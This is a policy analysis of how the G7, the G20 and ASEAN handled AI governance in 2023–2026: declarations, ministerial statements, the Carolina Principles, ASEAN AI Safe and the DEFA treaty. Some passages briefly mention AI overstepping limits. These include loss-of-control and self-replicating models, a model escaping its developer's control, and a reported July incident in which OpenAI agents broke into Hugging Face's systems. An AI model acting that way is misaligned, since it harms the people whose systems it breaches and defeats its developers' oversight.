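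G7 leaders discussed access to frontier models, including a "trusted partners" arrangement, and the use of AI in attacks on computer systems. Bitter notes that France had invited AI company heads from every G7 country and one from India, and takes this as a sign that the members other than the United States do not want to depend on American models. They had seen what such dependence could mean a few days earlier, when Anthropic's models were suspended.

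The session produced no adopted text, and public knowledge of its results comes largely from President Emmanuel Macron's closing press conference. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron described a platform through which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information on security threats. "This is exactly what we have agreed up," he said, adding that ministers would finalise the work in September. But the leaders' paragraph on frontier models contains neither a platform nor common standards for those models. The leaders may well have reached an understanding during the session, but it does not have the standing of the nine declarations, and another leader could remember it differently.

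The idea then became less ambitious in ministerial talks. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026). Digital ministers met online on 20 October, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. The statement mentions a dedicated high-level group only as an option for improving coordination, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), which relies on the Japanese government's provisional translation.

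The October statement, however, goes further in substance than anything the leaders adopted at Evian. It covers unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over a model, as well as misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release, and France recorded that G7 members need to coordinate how they share information on risks and incidents. The statement also builds on the Hiroshima process and suggests using its reporting framework, so the process is still active at ministerial level.

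France found some partners for a stronger text outside the G7. On 9 November it joined Canada and others in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), on AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, but the United States did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to provide for outside testing "where appropriate".

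### Has the G7 dropped safety for growth?

The G7's focus has arguably shifted from AI safety towards adoption and growth. In 2023, leaders backed a long list of steps for developers to take to prevent disasters. In 2025, they produced a plan for selling AI to small firms and government offices. In 2026, they included frontier models in a statement about growth, asked officials to discuss "opportunities" along with risks, and did not mention the Hiroshima process.

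The other reading is that the G7 has moved from general principles to particular dangers. A request to a named group of bank supervisors about cyberattacks at least has a specific recipient, while a code addressed to every developer about every risk is easy to welcome but hard to act on. For example, in May 2026 the G7's Cybersecurity Working Group, which was new at the time of the Apulia summit, published a list of the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of a system's components that lets users find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. According to the G7 (2026), Germany and Italy negotiated the list.

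The table compares the dangers named in five texts. The Evian column covers the growth statement and the call on minors.

| Danger | Code of conduct, 2023 | Kananaskis leaders, 2025 | Digital ministers, May 2026 | Evian leaders, June 2026 | Chair's statement, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
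| Self-replication or loss of control | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Risks to the financial system | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harm to children | As a research topic | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The first reading fits Kananaskis well but not 2026, when both leaders and ministers returned to risks. The second fits 2026 better, although leaders took up only some of the dangers. Finance ministries already had a cyber group, and digital ministers had already written principles on children, so the leaders could hand each subject to people who were working on it. No G7 group is responsible for dealing with a model that escapes its developer's control, and that danger appears in 2026 only in the October chair's statement. The high-level group that France listed there as an option might take on that work if the incoming American presidency pursues the idea.

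## What has the G20 agreed on AI, and how did the United States, China and Europe accept the same text?

The G20 first agreed on AI in June 2019, when its trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and adopted the G20 AI Principles. They drew the wording from a recommendation that the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, had adopted in May. G20 leaders welcomed the principles at Osaka a few weeks later. China, India and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, were therefore supporting a text they had not written.

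Under the five principles, people and organisations that build or run AI systems should aim for wide benefits, respect human rights and the rule of law, explain how a system reaches its results, keep it secure and safe, and answer for how it works. A system should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", even when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. The OECD text also has five recommendations for governments, on subjects such as research funding and retraining workers. G20 ministers supported the principles but only "took note" of the recommendations, which is diplomatic language for acknowledging them without agreeing to them.

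Later presidencies mostly added text on development and access to AI. At New Delhi in 2023, leaders reaffirmed the principles and promised further discussions on international governance and a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that would also take account of AI's risks. They listed safety, human oversight and bias among the problems to address. At Rio in 2024, leaders gave more space to inequality and to workers, whose rights and welfare AI might harm. At Johannesburg in 2025, with the United States absent, they backed an initiative to give Africa more computing power, trained people and data for AI. Leaders did not set up a body to test AI models at any of these three summits.

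### The Chapel Hill texts

The American presidency shifted the G20's AI discussions from development to growth. On 1 and 2 September 2026, the Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the G20's innovation ministers at Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The ministers adopted the *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026), which has six "pillars", and a separate list called the Carolina Principles. The table summarises the pillars.

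| Pillar | What the ministers agreed |
|---|---|
| Pro-innovation policy | Design flexible rules that promote innovation, with the Carolina Principles as a guide |
| AI in public services | Try out promising uses, measure the results and expand the ones that work |
| Skills | Retrain workers, support apprenticeships and teach people about AI, partly through voluntary partnerships with companies |
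| Intellectual property | Keep studying how existing law applies to AI, and leave copyright questions to each member's legal process |
| Standards | Use AI to compare countries' product standards, and advance the science of measuring AI |
| Supply chains | Expand manufacturing, diversify suppliers and share non-sensitive data voluntarily |

Most sentences in the statement begin with phrases such as "we recognize" or "we seek to", which commit nobody to a particular result. The ministers used the firmer "we will" for a few subjects, including workers' skills, AI in public services and involving the private sector. They set no deadlines and promised no money.

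The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) covers emerging technologies in general and does not use the term "AI", although news reports described the principles as rules for AI. It rests on the theory that governments face similar questions each time a technology moves from the laboratory to the market. The ministers set out 24 aims in three groups, which follow that path.

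The first group has seven aims on research. Governments should fund basic science in ways that attract private investors, cut paperwork for grants, and provide shared laboratories and data. They should also share what researchers learned from abandoned projects, so that others do not repeat the work.

The eight aims in the second group are about getting a new product from testing to sale. They include regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a company can test a product without following every normal rule. The ministers also wanted faster permits for pilot projects and encouraged governments to become early customers for new technologies.

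The third group has nine aims and contains most of the material on regulation. Under these aims, governments should apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They should also review rules that no longer suit the technology and consider what people lose when a useful product arrives late.

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals an AI system that recommends drug doses. Under these principles, the regulator that already approves medical devices would normally oversee it. If that regulator's rules were written for devices that stay the same after approval, but this system changes every week, the government would have a reason to write a new rule for updates.

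No single sector's regulator is clearly responsible for a general-purpose frontier model, because the same model can write hospital letters and look for flaws in a bank's software. The ministers did not explain how to divide that responsibility. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) argues that their approach puts the burden on agencies poorly equipped to deal with autonomous systems.

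### What the members wanted

Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press the others not to create new regulatory organisations for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Nearly all of the largest AI companies are American, and they generally want less regulation, or at least to help write it. The administration also worried about competition from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said this competition had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries using American technology.

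The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) gives the best argument for Washington's position. Governments would be designing institutions around a technology that nobody understands well, and those institutions would be slow to correct. But the United States also hosts most of the leading developers, so it has less to gain from international oversight than countries that host none. Developing countries that can neither build advanced models nor regulate them effectively may benefit most from international standards, but they are also the least able to insist on them.

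*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the US administration was still debating a new AI body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The White House had also finalised, but not published, a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the G20 ministers that he opposed a new regulator because many laws already apply to AI. An explicit ban on new regulators could therefore have embarrassed the United States.

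Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety", a government spokesperson said before the meeting.

China wanted more international governance. Its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that the United Nations should be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Jiang called for open, fair and non-discriminatory global standards and repeated President Xi Jinping's call for a widely accepted global framework for governing AI. He also defended open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries. China's position was almost the opposite of the American request, although its support for open source also helps its own developers.

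The European Union already had the AI Act and was not going to repeal it because of a G20 statement. On 1 September, the day the meeting opened, the European Commission sent its first requests for information under the Act to more than 30 AI providers (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). Most of the questions were about safety and copyright.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Axios at Chapel Hill that the European and American systems differ less in practice than they appear to. Europe regulates in advance, while American protections often come from court cases and hundreds of state laws. She is partly right. In August, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general and agreed to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and usually comes after people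 have complained of harm. Virkkunen also had a diplomatic reason to play down the difference, because she had come to agree on a text with the Americans.

### How the wording brought them together

The governments have mostly not explained who asked for which words, but Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said the documents included several Russian positions, according to Vesti's *Шадаев назвал успешной встречу G20 по инновациям в США* (2026). He named respect for national sovereignty, a risk-based approach to innovation, and overcoming barriers to international technology transfer.

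The other matches in the table are inferences from members' public positions and existing laws. They show why a member could accept a phrase but don't prove that the member proposed it.

| Wording | Whom it probably suited | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Members should "preserve national sovereignty" | United States, China, Russia, EU | Each keeps control of its own rules |
| "while allowing for engagement in international discussions" | China, Canada, EU | Talks at the UN and elsewhere can continue |
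| Existing sector rules "where appropriate" | United States, EU | Washington gets its preferred approach, but each member decides when it applies |
| "risk-based approaches" | EU, Russia | The AI Act puts stricter duties on riskier systems, and Russia claims the phrase as its own |
| "respect for fundamental freedoms" | EU, Canada, United States | Each can read its own idea of freedom into the phrase |
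| "open, fair, non-discriminatory" competition | China | Jiang used similar words about standards |
| A reference to the 2019 principles | EU, Canada | The older text covers safety and human rights |

The sentence on sovereignty was probably central to the agreement. The ministers called on members to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty in governing emerging technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The first half gave Washington a reason to refuse a new international regulator. The EU could also accept this wording, because the EU counts as a member and the AI Act is its own policy. China and Russia have long argued that each state should govern its own part of the internet, so they had little reason to object.

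The second half kept China's preferred UN route open without mentioning the UN. The wording is weaker than in New Delhi, where leaders promised to promote discussions on international governance for AI. At Chapel Hill, ministers merely allowed members to take part in discussions and did not say what those discussions should achieve.

"Fundamental freedoms" is also vague. A European official might think of privacy and protection from discrimination, and an American official of free speech, which the Trump administration accuses European technology rules of restricting. UN texts often pair the phrase with "human rights", but neither of the Chapel Hill texts uses that term.

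The ministers handled copyright much as G20 leaders at Bali had handled the war in Ukraine, by describing a disagreement. In one sentence they mentioned both the "prior and express consent" of rights holders and the exceptions that let people use protected works without permission. They said such doctrines had helped balance the interests of creators and innovators in some members' jurisdictions, and left their application to AI to each member's legal system. Governments can accept this wording whether or not they think AI companies should have to ask authors before training on their books.

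Shadaev's account of technology transfer shows how differently the text can be read. The ministers explicitly mention technology transfer only in the pillar on supply chains, where they list "technology transfer requirements not on a voluntary basis" among unnecessary barriers to markets. Western companies have long complained that some governments, especially China's, make foreign firms hand over technology in exchange for market access. Shadaev presented the outcome as support for removing barriers to transfer, which would suit a country under heavy Western sanctions. The ministers' sentence does not support that reading very well, although he may have had other passages in mind, such as the one on voluntary technology partnerships.

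In the same list, the ministers objected to "unnecessary" requirements to store data within a country. China and Russia both have such requirements, but they can call theirs necessary.

The ministers wrote that consumers would decide which AI models best meet their needs. American companies could welcome this as an argument against governments favouring local products, and Chinese companies could welcome it because their open-weight models are often cheap to use. The ministers also encouraged access to "secure and trustworthy" models but did not say who decides which models qualify, so the United States could still warn other countries against Chinese ones.

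Every side also failed to get something it wanted. The ministers left out the UN and open source, which China had wanted mentioned, and Canada's phrase "public trust and safety". They did write about building public trust, but mainly as a way to get more people to use new technologies. The Europeans kept a reference to the 2019 principles, but the ministers only "acknowledge" them as part of the G20's earlier work. At New Delhi, leaders had reaffirmed their commitment to them. The United States did not get a promise to avoid new institutions.

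TechRepublic explains the deal partly by saying that the United States and China both want to keep outside restrictions on their AI companies light. This is plausible for Washington, but it fits poorly with Jiang's call for a global framework. A simpler explanation is that China gave up almost nothing by signing at Chapel Hill and could continue to promote the UN elsewhere. China was not accepting everything the Americans wrote that week, since it had just objected to four paragraphs at the finance ministers' meeting in Asheville.

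US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another explanation afterwards. He said that governments sometimes stay out of a consensus to make a point, but that at Chapel Hill they had kept to the topics under discussion, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Keeping to technology probably helped, because the ministers did not have to settle wars or tariffs. Lutnick still called the result "an enormous amount of work".

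Lutnick also said that "all 20 countries" had agreed. He may have been counting the eighteen countries and two regional unions left in the G20 without South Africa. The ministers described themselves more carefully as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", and the British government used a similar description when it published the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026).

### Did the G20 agree not to create AI regulators?

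Neither of the adopted texts bans new AI regulators, national or international, though several news reports gave the opposite impression. TechRepublic reported in its headline that the G20 backed a push to "avoid new AI regulators", and Stan describes the Carolina Principles as urging governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.

The ministers wanted governments to look first to existing law and the agencies that enforce it, and to add new rules only to fill gaps rather than duplicate existing protections. That favours the American approach. But the ministers also expected governments to need some new rules. In the second group of principles, they wanted evidence from real-world tests to inform the "revision or development of effective and appropriate regulations".

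Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who presented the principles, said drones needed new regulations because existing aviation rules were not written for large-scale drone delivery. A government could make the same argument about frontier models and set up an agency to oversee them. Other members might object that existing agencies could have done the job, but no sentence in the principles forbids creating a new one.

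The confusion probably comes from mixing up the adopted texts with remarks made before and during the meeting. The White House official described an American aim before the meeting. Kratsios argued on the first day that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem", but the ministers did not adopt that sentence. TechRepublic also reports that the members backed rules for demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical risks. That idea is not in the principles either, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, expressed it at the meeting in very similar words.

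The American summary was more modest. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) described the Carolina Principles as a call to invest in basic research, help new products reach the market and enable trusted adoption.

The preference for existing rules may still matter because, as The Next Web points out, national regulators can cite G20 language when they act at home. A minister who opposes a new AI agency can quote a text that China, the EU and the United States all accepted. Supporters of an agency can cite the text's exception for novel problems, but they have the harder case to make.

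### Where did "safety" go?

The word "safety" appears once in the Chapel Hill statement and never in the Carolina Principles. That one use is about product testing, not dangerous AI. In the pillar on standards, the ministers wrote that AI could help governments "compare safety, performance, simulation, and testing data", so that companies need not repeat tests for each market.

By contrast, "trustworthy" appears nine times in the statement, usually together with "secure". Those words cover part of safety. A secure model is one that outsiders cannot easily steal, tamper with or take over. But a secure model could still help its users with a cyberattack, or behave in ways its developer never intended.

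Counting words can exaggerate the change, because the ministers also wrote about "protecting our peoples from risks" and included risk management in their advice on sandboxes. But they named none of the dangers listed in the G7's code of conduct, such as biological weapons or models that copy themselves. Their reference to the 2019 principles brings in safety only indirectly, through the older text.

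The ministers had recent reasons to discuss these dangers. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Virkkunen referred at the meeting to weaknesses that rogue models had exposed. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board warned finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Since the full drafts are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone unsuccessfully proposed a paragraph on such risks, or whether members didn't try because they expected the United States to refuse.

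### What was planned for Miami

As of early December 2026, G20 leaders were due to meet at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by the US president's family. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts expected AI to be a major topic.

Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026) reports that the sherpas had discussed the draft leaders' declaration at their third meeting, in Washington at the start of October. In early November, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Pankin, said that negotiations over the wording were well under way and that the draft focused on economic problems, according to Vesti's *МИД России сообщил о подготовке итогового документа саммита G20 в США* (2026). Pankin did not mention AI in the remarks that Vesti quoted. According to Patrick, the Americans had tried in June to limit the declaration to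 a short list of subjects, which also did not include AI.

Before the ministers met in Chapel Hill, The Next Web expected members to spend the three months until the summit negotiating against the American position on AI institutions. The ministers instead agreed on wording within two days, at least in public. The leaders could therefore address AI by welcoming the Chapel Hill statement in a sentence or two. Reopening it would revive disputes over the UN, safety and new regulators, days before a summit where members already disagreed about trade.

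The leaders' private meetings might matter more for AI than the declaration. In July, Patrick reported that Trump was likely to meet Xi in Miami, and one delegate complained to Patrick that the Americans were treating the summit as a pretty backdrop for a photograph of the two. Any understanding they reached would be bilateral and would not need the other members' agreement.

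## What has ASEAN agreed on AI?

ASEAN's digital ministers adopted voluntary guides on AI in 2024 and 2025. In October 2025 the leaders agreed to create ASEAN AI Safe, a network on AI safety. In November 2026 economic ministers signed DEFA, a treaty on digital trade that also covers AI.

The latest step is the first with legal force, but it is much less clear that ASEAN's promises about AI have become firmer, because the network had not formally opened by July 2026 and AI seems to be a small part of DEFA.

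| Agreement | Date | Adopted by | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | Digital ministers | None | Published |
| Expanded guide on generative AI | January 2025 | Digital ministers | None | Published |
| Responsible AI Roadmap | January 2025 | Digital ministers | None | Runs to 2030 |
| Declaration creating ASEAN AI Safe | 26 October 2025 | Leaders | None | No reported launch |
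| DEFA | 14 November 2026 | Economic ministers | Binding once in force | Members are completing domestic approval |

### Two guides and a roadmap

The Guide on AI Governance and Ethics is for organisations that design, build or use AI for commercial, non-military purposes. It covers conventional AI, such as a system that scores loan applications, while the later guide covers chatbots. Its seven principles are transparency, fairness, security and safety, reliability, attention to human needs, privacy, and accountability. They resemble the principles the G20 took from the OECD.

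Organisations should apply the principles when deciding who is responsible for an AI system, how much control people keep over its decisions, how staff manage its data and check its performance, and what to tell customers.

The advice on human control is the most practical. An organisation should first consider how likely a system is to cause harm and how serious it would be. An online shop can let a system recommend shoes with nobody checking. A bank might want an employee to make the final decision on a loan, since a wrong refusal could ruin a small business. For risks in between, a person can watch the system and take over if something goes wrong.

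The expanded guide of January 2025 covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and is mainly for policymakers. Its nine areas include incident reporting, testing, ways to show where content came from, and research on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Digital ministers also approved the Responsible AI Roadmap that month to give governments practical tools for applying the advice.

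Both guides show Singapore's influence. The four areas in the first match those in a framework Singapore published for its own companies in 2020, and the nine areas in the second match those in its 2024 framework for generative AI. A member with experienced officials and a finished national text can save the others a lot of drafting, and in return it gets regional rules that its companies already know.

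ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao Kim Hourn, called the first guide a "baseline standard" in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (2025). "Baseline" can only mean a starting point here, not a required minimum, because companies don't have to follow the guide and no ASEAN body checks whether they do.

The guides are voluntary partly because digital ministers cannot bind companies by approving a document together. Binding rules would have needed a treaty or eleven national laws. Another reason is that many members were not ready to enforce rules. Only six had explicit AI strategies, according to *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a brief from ERIA, a research institute that advises ASEAN governments.

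Because ASEAN's guides are voluntary, members can also pass stricter rules of their own, and their neighbours need not follow. Vietnam's AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it sets stricter requirements for riskier systems, including documentation, testing and human oversight. Organisations have a year to bring their existing systems into line, or 18 months if the systems are used in hospitals, schools or banks (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). Two days before the law took effect, a technology industry association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium.

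### Is ASEAN AI Safe operating?

Malaysia led the work on ASEAN AI Safe and made it a priority when it chaired ASEAN in 2025. Its Ministry of Digital ran a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (MyDIGITAL, 2025), a Malaysian government release. ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October. In its opening, they reaffirmed a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

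ASEAN's leaders put "safety" in the name of their new body four months after G7 leaders at Kananaskis dropped "safe" from their usual phrase about AI. The ASEAN leaders seem to have had a broad range of everyday harms in mind. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity among the problems the governments acknowledged. This is a reasonable place for the region to start, since online scams are an enormous problem in Southeast Asia, but these concerns are quite different from the biological weapons and self-copying models in the G7's code of conduct.

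The network is supposed to pool expertise, help officials develop policy, spread good practice, and connect governments with universities, companies and civil society. MyDIGITAL also lists promoting AI safety research among the network's functions. CADE reports that the network will be voluntary and non-binding and will respect national sovereignty. It will therefore have no power to order a test, demand information from a developer or keep a model off the market.

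The network is also fairly low in ASEAN's hierarchy. The Working Group on AI Governance, made up of national officials, sits below a meeting of senior digital officials, who report to the digital ministers. AI Safe is to support both groups. In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), adopted on 16 January, the ministers gave the working group the lead on AI and named AI Safe as an example of a "supporting mechanism". Most of the AI work they listed was about using the technology: sharing experience of building AI infrastructure, exploring practical applications, and setting up sandboxes.

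In late 2025, Malaysia planned to present detailed arrangements to the digital ministers in January 2026 and then open a headquarters early that year, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). A secretariat would run the network, and a governing council of senior ASEAN officials would set its direction.

The January meeting confirmed part of this. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reports that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and that the ministers had endorsed the leaders' declaration. In the reported remarks, Gobind did not mention approval of the detailed arrangements or give an opening date.

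Six months later, on 18 July 2026, Kao told a conference in Shanghai that the network "will be formally established within this year", according to the published text of his *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). There has been no public sign of a launch since, nor of a budget, staff or work in the network's name. ASEAN AI Safe is therefore best described as an agreed plan with a host country. News reports that ASEAN had "launched" it in October 2025 were about the declaration.

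Who will pay for the network is also unclear. A secretariat hosted by Malaysia presumably avoids the limits of ASEAN's equal contributions, because the host can cover much of the cost, but the network may then depend on one government's interest. Malaysia's term as chair ended at the end of 2025, and the Philippines, the next chair, chose AI for small businesses as its own project.

In the same speech, Kao made the stronger claim that governments agree AI "must not surpass or replace humans". The digital ministers adopted no such position in Hanoi. They described AI as "a new form of essential infrastructure" and a "key enabler" of the region's digital future.

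### What DEFA adds

DEFA's main purpose is to make it easier to do business online across borders. A Thai company selling in several ASEAN countries faces different rules on electronic documents, payments and data in each, and DEFA's common rules should reduce these differences. Governments hope this will help the region's digital economy reach $2 trillion by 2030, about double what it would reach on current trends, according to *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026).

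Negotiations began in September 2023 under Thailand's leadership. ASEAN (2025) announced their "substantial conclusion" after fourteen rounds, on 24 October 2025, two days before the leaders adopted the AI Safe declaration. Officials settled the remaining points in Manila in late May 2026, and ministers from all eleven members signed the agreement on 14 November.

Singapore's trade ministry had said that the governments would publish DEFA's text in time for the signing, but they did not, and it was still not public on 15 November, according to *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. The Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page reports that labour groups in the Philippines criticised the lack of transparency and asked for public consultations. Readers therefore have to infer what DEFA requires on AI from officials' descriptions and similar treaties.

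Officials say the digital economy agreement covers AI. Singapore's ministry said in May that the agreement "breaks new ground" by addressing AI, financial technology and the protection of source code, according to *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026). Kao, in his Shanghai speech, placed AI under "cooperation in emerging technologies", which probably means a promise to work together on AI, with few specific duties. In 蕃新聞's summaries of two news agencies' reports on her speech at the signing, the Philippine trade secretary, Cristina Roque, spoke of e-commerce, payments, data, cybersecurity and electronic waste, but not AI.

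VCCI's *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism* compares DEFA to the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020. Under that treaty, the three governments "shall endeavour to promote" ethical and governance frameworks for AI. This is only weakly binding, since a government that makes some effort has complied even if nothing changes. If DEFA's negotiators borrowed this wording, DEFA would give the ASEAN guides some political support without requiring any company to follow them.

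The rules on source code could matter more in practice. Such clauses in trade agreements usually bar governments from requiring foreign companies to hand over their code as a condition of selling their products. They protect trade secrets but can also hinder inspection. For example, a Vietnamese regulator might suspect that a foreign hiring system unfairly rejects women and want to see how it ranks applicants. Many source-code clauses have an exception for regulators' investigations, and some are broad enough to cover this case. Whether DEFA limits the oversight of AI depends on whether its clause has such an exception and whether the clause covers algorithms as well as code.

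#### How members would settle a dispute

Under Article 24 of the ASEAN Charter, disputes over an economic agreement go through ASEAN's protocol on dispute settlement unless the agreement provides otherwise. The governments first consult each other. If that fails, a panel can hear the case, and senior economic officials must adopt its report unless they all agree to reject it. A losing government therefore cannot block the ruling alone, as it could under the usual consensus rule.

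This dispute procedure is quite strong on paper, but members have apparently never taken a case through it to a ruling. They also sometimes exempt digital rules from such procedures. For example, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement between ten ASEAN members and other Asia-Pacific countries, excludes its chapter on electronic commerce from its dispute system. DEFA's negotiators may have done the same with the provisions on AI, especially if these only call for cooperation.

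#### When the treaty takes effect

Officials have given two dates for DEFA's entry into force. The ASEAN Secretariat expected it in "early 2027", according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). Singapore's trade ministry said it would be 180 days after signing, according to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026). That would be 13 May 2027. Some of the confusion may come from Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, who hoped to have the first projects ready by the time the treaty took effect and spoke of benefits early in the year.

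The Thai commerce minister's account supports the later date. Suphajee Suthumpun said each country will now complete its domestic procedures so that DEFA can take effect by May 2027, according to Bangkokbiznews' *'ศุภจี' ปิดดีล DEFA 11 ชาติอาเซียน* (2026). May 2027 is only a target, because some governments need formal approval at home. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld in March that the Philippines would have to ratify the treaty.

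In January 2019, ASEAN ministers signed the electronic commerce agreement that DEFA replaces, but that agreement took effect only in December 2021. JETRO's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025), a report from Japan's trade promotion agency, predicted that DEFA would take effect 12 to 18 months after signing. If the 180 days run regardless of which members have ratified, DEFA could take effect in May with some members not yet bound.

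DEFA also lets countries start a project when they are ready and others join later, much as ASEAN Minus X does. Gan gave the example of a few members allowing data to flow across their borders in one sector, with safeguards for privacy, business secrets and national security. Members kept some freedom to set their own rules. techUK, a British technology trade association, notes that Indonesia can still require customs declarations for digital imports, and warns companies not to expect uniform rules immediately.

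### The Manila summit and offers from outside

DEFA was the main AI-related result of the ASEAN leaders' meeting in Manila from 15 to 17 November 2026. The Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., handed the signed agreement to Kao at the opening ceremony. The leaders' discussions that day were about energy, food and economic cooperation, according to Xinhua.

Kao said in July that members were also preparing a leaders' declaration for the Manila summit, with an action plan, on using AI to help micro, small and medium-sized firms grow. It is unclear whether the leaders adopted it. The Thai minister's summary of the summit, as reported by Bangkokbiznews, did not mention it. Singapore intends to continue this work as chair in 2027 with shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin,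 2026).

Outside powers also used the Manila meetings to offer cooperation. On 16 November, China and ASEAN named 2027 their Year of AI Cooperation. China's premier, Li Qiang, offered "AI plus" cooperation, China's term for adding AI to existing industries and services. Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) describes small, practical examples. A disease-control centre in a Chinese border city works with Vietnamese provinces on a bilingual AI platform that detects outbreaks early. A Chinese company and local partners use satellite images, drones and ground sensors to improve crops in Laos and Cambodia.

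Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has reason to make the offer sound attractive. Even so, projects like these can reach health offices and farms long before a regional safety body publishes its first report. Naming a year creates little commitment. The upgraded China–ASEAN trade agreement, due to take effect on 1 December 2026, is a firmer basis for cooperation because it is binding and has provisions on the digital economy.

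China may also hope for support in global negotiations. Xu Liping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that ASEAN countries could take part in China's efforts to promote international mechanisms for governing AI. Kao had already called in Shanghai for closer coordination with China on "standards, capacity-building, and cross-border data and safety norms". But he was speaking at a Chinese conference, and a Secretary-General's speech does not commit ASEAN's members.

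India's offer was narrower. On 17 November, India and ASEAN committed to the responsible and ethical use of AI in disaster management, including risk assessment, early warning and response coordination, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). This subject is useful and easy for all sides to agree on in a region with frequent typhoons, floods and earthquakes.

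### How the members' differences shape the texts

Income per person in Singapore is more than fifty times that in Myanmar. Singapore has a national AI safety institute, while some other ASEAN members are still developing their first AI strategy. Several members could not currently enforce a rule strict enough to require much change from Singapore.

The members have mostly dealt with this by giving everyone the same text and letting each country move at its own pace. The guides are voluntary, AI Safe is supposed to take account of each country's "stages of maturity", and DEFA lets members that are ready go first. Gan defended this flexibility at the signing by saying that ASEAN could now advance without waiting for its slowest member. The flexibility weakens safety, however, because a company can avoid strict AI rules by basing its business in a member that has not caught up, and a voluntary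 network can do little about it.

The gap in capacity also affects who writes the texts. Singapore supplied the model for the guides, Malaysia designed AI Safe, and Thailand chaired the DEFA talks. Members with fewer specialists can object to a draft, but they are less able to write a competing one. Much of what they can get is training, which almost every ASEAN text on AI promises as "capacity building".

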